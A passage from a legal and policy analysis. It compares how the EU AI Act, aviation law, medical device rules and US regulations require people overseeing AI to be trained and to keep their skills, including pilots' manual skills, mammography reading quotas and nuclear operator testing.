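The Act's AI requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108. It amends the aviation Basic Regulation, 2018/1139, under which the EU writes its detailed aviation rules. When the Commission adopts rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 13 and 14. It need not copy them, which gives EASA, whose draft rules are part of this work, room to adapt them to aviation. Article 26 is in a different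 part of the Act and does not carry over, so the Commission need not reproduce the deployer's duty to use competent, trained people.

Article 108 originally amended six articles of the Basic Regulation, among them those on airworthiness. The 2026 regulation added the same paragraph to seven more, including Article 27, on training, testing and checking aircrew, and Article 53, its counterpart for air traffic controllers. The European Union describes the addition as a technical correction, and it does not create a duty to train people for AI. Article 27 concerns simulators and the people and organisations that train and test aircrew, so the paragraph might affect, say, the rules for an AI system built into a simulator, but it does not require any airline to train a pilot.

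A part of the Basic Regulation that has nothing to do with AI protects pilots' old skills. EASA's *Essential requirements for aircrew* (2018) reproduces it: "An appropriate level of competence in practical skill must be maintained." Pilots must prove their competence in regular tests or checks, which must be more frequent for riskier activities. The skills include navigation, flying on instruments alone and handling emergencies, and are similar to those Casner's pilots had trouble with. Training organisations must also manage the risk that their own standards deteriorate.

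No article of the AI Act contains a comparable duty. The aviation text specifies the skill, makes the duty permanent and requires proof, and the recency rules and simulator checks put it into practice. Its one weakness is that pilots must keep the skills "appropriate" to their functions on the aircraft, which could matter as AI takes on more of the flying. If a future system did all the navigating, an airline could argue that navigation was no longer one of the pilot's functions, unless the rules treated taking over from the system as a function.

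### Medical devices and the United States

Hospitals have no such exemption, because medical devices are in Section A. During the negotiations, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* argued for lighter duties in sectors that already have their own safety laws, and named medical devices as an example. The final text moved only machinery to Section B, but it lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals will have to use competent overseers even if the Commission limits the developers' duties.

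The EU's Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, is better on training than the AI Act in one respect. It requires manufacturers to provide, where appropriate, "training to users", meaning the people who handle the device. Article 9 of the AI Act has almost the same phrase but uses "deployers" instead of "users". The instructions for a medical device must also state any special training or qualifications its users need, which Article 13 of the AI Act does not require. National law adds duties for hospitals. In Germany, for example, only people with the necessary training or experience may operate medical devices. These rules all concern learning to use the device safely, and none requires doctors to show that they can still manage without it.

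The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so a private company there has no general duty to train its staff to oversee AI. But in April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to ensure adequate training and assessment for people who operate "high-impact" AI. This instruction applies to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private hospital.

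American law protects old skills only in particular professions, much as European law does for pilots. Federal rules on mammography quality require doctors who interpret mammograms to have read at least 960 examinations in the previous two years, an average of 40 a month. But the rules do not require doctors to read any of them without AI. A radiologist who saw the software's marks on all 960 would comply, and might have had no practice at searching an unmarked image.

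The rules for nuclear power are stricter. Licensed reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts, pass an operating test every year and pass a written examination at least every two years. The plant's owner must run the training programme that prepares them, so both the company and the individual have a duty. Neither EU nor American law yet requires as much of doctors who work with diagnostic models.
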